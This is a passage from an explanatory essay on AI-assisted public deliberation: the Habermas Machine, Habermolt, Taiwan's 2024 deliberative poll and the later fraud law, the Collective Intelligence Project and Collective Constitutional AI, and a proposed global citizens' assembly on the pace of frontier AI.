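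The main weakness is the scoring. An AI judge rated each message for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. The judge ran on the same language model as the chatbot, so it may have favoured a style the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its ratings with those of another model and had people check 108 messages. These checks make a serious error less likely but do not replace human scoring of whole discussions.

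Participants in all three conditions changed their opinions by about the same amount overall, but those who used the chatbot changed more before the discussion began. This is mildly reassuring about manipulation. The approach also keeps the conversation between people, which the Habermas Machine removes, but it saves less labour because somebody still has to organise the groups and write up what they agree on.

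### Public acceptance and use outside the laboratory

Most people who tried the Habermas Machine seem to have liked it. In surveys, they usually said they had influenced the result and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But they were paid volunteers who had already agreed to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes another study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, and those sceptical of AI were the most reluctant. Participants in that study did not try such a system, so some might change their minds after using one.

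If people who distrust AI decline to take part, an AI-mediated assembly could have too few of them, even if its organisers use sortition. This would be especially damaging in an assembly about AI. Offering a human mediator as an alternative would help, but it would slow the process somewhat.

No government appears to have used the Habermas Machine for a public decision. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* describes a Washington pilot of another online platform, DELiberationIO. The platform's developers hope it will help the city government understand what residents want.

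A public website called Habermolt borrows the idea of a single consensus statement but automates much more of the process. Its AI agents interview their users, then write opinions, propose statements and rank them on the users' behalf, often while the users are away. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, report on 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words.

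Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email invites them to do so. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but most probably hadn't checked. Habermolt saves people time by letting them skip deliberation, and this lack of participation is a small example of the problem that better democratic processes are supposed to solve.

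## Randomly selected citizens: Taiwan's 2024 assembly and the Collective Intelligence Project

Citizens' assemblies require far more of participants than Habermolt does, and they take much longer. In 2020 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed 289 deliberative processes in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*. The average citizens' assembly met for almost 19 days spread over 47 weeks, not counting preparation or the government's response. Among the 55 processes of all types for which the OECD had data, public authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of cases and none in 11%. These figures may be too high, because governments that ignored their citizens' advice had little reason to keep records. Assessments of uptake also depend on who makes them. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's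 2019–20 climate convention "without filter", but its members later gave his government 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken the proposals into account.

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held a one-afternoon online deliberative poll. Taiwan is often cited as proof that deliberation can be much faster, and Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has since told audiences that the participants' ideas became law within months and all but ended a type of online fraud. These claims are stronger than the published record supports.

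### One afternoon, 447 people

Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, describes how the poll worked. A university institute and Fishkin's lab at Stanford organised it for the ministry. They texted 200,000 randomly generated mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid responses, or 0.9%. Some of the numbers probably belonged to nobody, which would make the true response rate somewhat higher. Of the 447 people who took part, 436 stayed throughout and completed the surveys before and after.

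They met in 44 online groups of about ten, 12 of which consisted of "digital practitioners". Tang has called the participants "statistically the same as the wider polity". That is hard to accept for the whole gathering, because over a quarter of the groups were made up of specialists. Even the other 32 groups contained only people willing to answer a government text message and spend a Saturday afternoon discussing AI.

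The groups watched two short introductory videos, discussed policy options that the organisers had prepared, and each chose two questions to put to a panel of academics. Afterwards, about 85% of participants supported stronger self-regulation by large platforms. About 89% wanted platforms to use new technology to check whether content was AI-generated, up only 2.6 percentage points from before. In Fishkin's Japanese pension poll, by comparison, support for the government's plan fell by 40 points. The Taiwanese participants did better on factual questions afterwards, but they mostly kept their opinions on checking for AI-generated content.

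The recommendations were so general that almost any law on online platforms would fit them. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, participants wanted the public to help shape AI rules, with penalties for breaking them. They also wanted large platforms to verify information, stop "false and fraudulent information" from spreading, and make it easier for people to choose trustworthy services.

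### Did the assembly produce a law?

In Tang's more specific account, the government asked people how to stop scam advertisements that used deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or recordings of real people). Participants had to persuade the nine others at their table before an idea could go further. Tang says TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model, then combined the proposals from all 44 rooms into one package, which Tang estimates would take human facilitators a week. According to Tang, more than 85% were happy with the package and the rest could live with it, so it became law.

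In interviews, Tang has described the main ideas as requiring advertisers to sign their ads digitally, making platforms pay victims' losses from unsigned ads, and slowing access to platforms that refuse to cooperate. Tang links these ideas to a digital signature act passed in May 2024 and to the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which the government proposed that May and the legislature passed in July, less than four months after the public deliberation.

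The official descriptions differ from this. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four questions, none of which mentions advertising or fraud. One is whether it is better to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision, and the other three are about how platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity". The published 85% is support for self-regulation, whereas the fraud act imposes duties on platforms and fines for breaking them. Participants could have wanted both, and the ministry's list does include penalties. There may also have been a separate vote on a package, but neither Liu nor the ministry reports one.

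The ministry also named no bill when it announced its next step, a meeting in late April about how to evaluate AI systems. Liu's record does not mention the fraud act either, although it was revised in December 2024, when the act was five months old. The record classifies the poll's effects as changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour.

Taiwan had begun to hold platforms liable before the assembly met. In *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, a discussion from late 2023, Tang explained that a recent amendment made platforms pay for victims' losses if they left a scam advertisement up after a warning. The assembly's participants may have arrived at the same idea independently, but the government already had it.

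### Why the scam advertisements disappeared

Tang's figure of a 94% fall in impersonation advertisements is plausible, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026) gives larger falls over a longer period. Fraud reports to the police fell much less, according to figures Premier Cho Jung-tai gave in 2025, published in the Taipei Times.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
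| Impersonation ads detected per week | 38,139 (2024 peak) | about 670 (June 2026) | 98% |
| High-risk investment ads detected per week | 77,484 (2024 peak) | about 388 (June 2026) | 99% |
| Reported fraud cases per month | 19,000 (2024 average) | 15,000 (July 2025) | about 22% |
| Reported investment scams per day | 175 (August 2024) | 87 (July 2025) | 50% |

The advertising figures compare the worst week of 2024 with an average week two years later, which exaggerates the trend a little. They also include only ads that the ministry's scans detect, so they would miss scammers who moved to private messages or learned to evade the software. The crime figures understate the trend, because reports from July 2025 partly reflect older scams. Cho said that nearly 95% of victims take six months to realise they were cheated.

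Taiwan's government made several changes at about the same time. The ministry began scanning advertising platforms in December 2023. In September 2024 it opened a website where the public can report scams, and it now tells platforms to remove more than 20,000 items a month. The government also requires the largest platforms to verify advertisers' names and delete fraudulent advertisements by a deadline. In May and June 2025 it fined Meta a total of NT$16 million (about $530,000) for failing to disclose who paid for advertisements on Facebook.

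The fraud act probably deserves a good part of the credit, since it provides the legal basis for the fines, but the assembly's role in getting the act passed is much less clear. Tang says that support from several parties followed the assembly. This may be its most important contribution, because no party had a majority in the legislature. Ministers could point to ordinary people who had discussed the problem and wanted firm action. But the bill might have passed in much the same form without the assembly. Taiwan did show that a government can recruit a few hundred people by lottery and get their considered opinions in an afternoon. It also legislated quickly, though on a problem the government already wanted to solve and with hardly any voters opposed.

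### The Collective Intelligence Project

The ministry organised the poll as an alignment assembly, the Collective Intelligence Project's name for a process in which members of the public help decide how AI should behave or be governed. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the project, a non-profit usually called CIP, because they thought governments and companies were treating progress, safety and public participation as goals that could not all be met at once. They hoped that better ways of gathering people's knowledge and preferences would make it possible to achieve all three. Tang, the best-known advocate of the Taiwanese assembly, is now a senior research fellow at CIP and so is not a neutral judge of the assembly.

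CIP and its partners held four assemblies in 2023, according to Tang. At the first, in March, participants used Polis to consider the risks of AI. People who disagreed sharply about how fast to develop it still agreed that deepfakes and election disinformation were urgent problems. In June, CIP and OpenAI asked 1,000 Americans to rank their concerns. Taiwan then held all-day workshops in two cities, and in October Anthropic published the results of an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI.

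Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written list of principles called a constitution. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it, and Anthropic then trains the model on the revised answers. In a second stage, an AI judge compares pairs of answers, and the training rewards the one that fits a principle better. Anthropic's staff had written the principles, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For the experiment, Anthropic and CIP asked about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative in age, sex, income and region, to write and vote on rules for an AI system.

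The participants proposed 1,127 statements on Polis and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers kept statements that had support across the opinion groups, merged overlapping ones and reworded them as instructions suitable for training. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced information and on making AI accessible to disabled people.

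Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, including age, race and disability. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who designs citizens' assemblies, takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one pair of models, now three years old. Principles that stress impartiality might also reduce measured bias regardless of who wrote them.

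The experiment changed a product slightly. In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respecting disabled people's rights to Claude 3's constitution and credited the public exercise for it. But the company did not make public drafting its normal practice. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the new constitution of January 2026, with comments from outside experts and Claude but none from the public.

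OpenAI has a similar record. In 2023 it paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that OpenAI never built anything as large as its reach would allow. But in August 2025 it revised parts of its published rules for model behaviour after comparing them with the preferences of about 1,000 people from several countries. Both companies have accepted some suggestions from the public, but each decided for itself when to ask, what to ask about and which answers to use.

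CIP has since turned to Global Dialogues, an international survey that repeatedly asks about 1,000 people in some 70 countries how they use AI and what they want from it. In 2025, participants tended to trust their AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. That should alarm anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, because people who feel this way may not object when officials hand decisions to machines. But the sample can't support precise claims. It averages about 14 people per country, too few to reveal much about any single country, and recruiting them online leaves out anyone without internet access. There is also no good evidence that the surveys have led a government or company to reverse a decision.

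### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to "pace the frontier", meaning slow the most advanced development until safety work and independent oversight can catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI backed the idea without working out the details. Eleven days after Amodei's call, Landemore and Tang (2026) proposed in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

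The argument begins with why nobody slows down alone. An American company fears its American rivals, and the United States fears China. Landemore and Tang think this is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. In Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone would rather share the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will go after the hare.

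Suppose a country gets 4 points if both countries slow down, 0 if it slows down while its rival races, and 3 if it races, whatever its rival does. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability $p$, slowing down is worth $4p$ on average and racing is worth 3. It should slow down if $p$ is above 3/4, so reassurance can change its decision. Now suppose instead that racing is worth 5 if the rival slows down and 1 if the rival also races. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so reassurance can't change the country's decision.

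Landemore and Tang think reassurance requires both a way to verify that others are slowing down and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which could provide the verification. But the companies choose the evaluators and define the risk thresholds the evaluators apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust the findings. An assembly that belongs to no company or country might be more credible.

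Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made the case for sortition in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*. Landemore's August 2026 plan addresses the broader question of what AI should be for. It starts with a consultation run through the major chatbots, which could produce a draft within months. Smaller groups would then discuss the draft online with AI facilitators. If time allowed, local and national assemblies would follow, along with referendums where possible, and a global assembly convened by the United Nations could approve, change or replace the earlier text.

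The early stages look feasible. Landemore cites an AI interviewer that Anthropic used in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week, and online group discussions that Meta held in 2022 with almost 6,500 people from 32 countries. But the companies chose the questions, and Anthropic reached only people who already used its product. Landemore also acknowledges that language models tend to flatten moral differences between cultures, which would be a serious fault in a tool for drafting global principles.

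#### Authority

Nobody has given a global assembly the right to decide anything. Even an assembly of 10,000 would include only about one in 800,000 people worldwide. Tang has acknowledged that most people would not have been invited, and would therefore also need local meetings and some form of direct democracy. Lafont's objection to deferring to a randomly chosen group is stronger here, because a citizen of Kenya or Peru could not vote out a government in Washington that followed the assembly's advice.

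A witness needs the trust of the American and Chinese governments, and a global assembly might not have it. If 1,000 members matched the world's population, about 170 would come from China and 40 from the United States. American officials would doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely, and Chinese officials might distrust an assembly organised by Western academics and funders. Having the UN convene the assembly would give it some standing, but the UN answers to governments, and the assembly is supposed to be independent of them.

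Ordinary citizens also cannot tell whether a company is secretly training a larger model, so they would have to rely on the same evaluators as everyone else. They are better placed to judge how much risk is acceptable and what benefits would justify it, so the assembly would be most useful for deciding the risk thresholds that companies now set for themselves.

#### Speed

AI companies can release several new models in the time an average citizens' assembly takes to meet. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) sensibly suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance, officials could act quickly within them during an emergency, and citizens could review those actions afterwards. This would work for a rule such as "stop training if evaluators find this ability", provided people foresaw the danger. DemNext's *AI governance*, a statement by an organisation that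 promotes sortition, suggests that deliberation may be a way to intentionally slow decisions enough to make them legitimate and safe. That is attractive if everyone waits for the result, but nobody has yet agreed to wait.

Meeting too early is also risky. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a response to an earlier plan for a world assembly, imagines a climate assembly in the early 1970s that treated air pollution as important and climate change as a problem for the distant future. Politicians could have cited that conclusion for years. A standing assembly that regularly revisited its decisions would be safer than a single event, but it would cost more.

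#### Enforcement

Landemore expects a global AI constitution to be binding only in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is. No court could enforce it, but campaigners and governments could cite it, and countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. Landemore accepts that many countries violate the declaration daily. A norm that takes decades to gain influence would also come too late to control the speed of a technology that changes every few months.

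In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) prefers the example of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, because it gave companies shared rules with a deadline. But the protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join, and manufacturers soon had substitutes to sell. If an assembly recommended a treaty of this kind, governments would still have to sign it.

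The United States currently shows no interest in doing so. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A leader who believes this is playing the version of the game in which racing is always better, so a trusted witness would not change his mind. An assembly could still matter if its reasons persuaded people that winning the race is less valuable, or more dangerous, than the president thinks. But in the five national polls that Hendrix compared, 55% to 77% of American adults already said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and their government had not acted on it.
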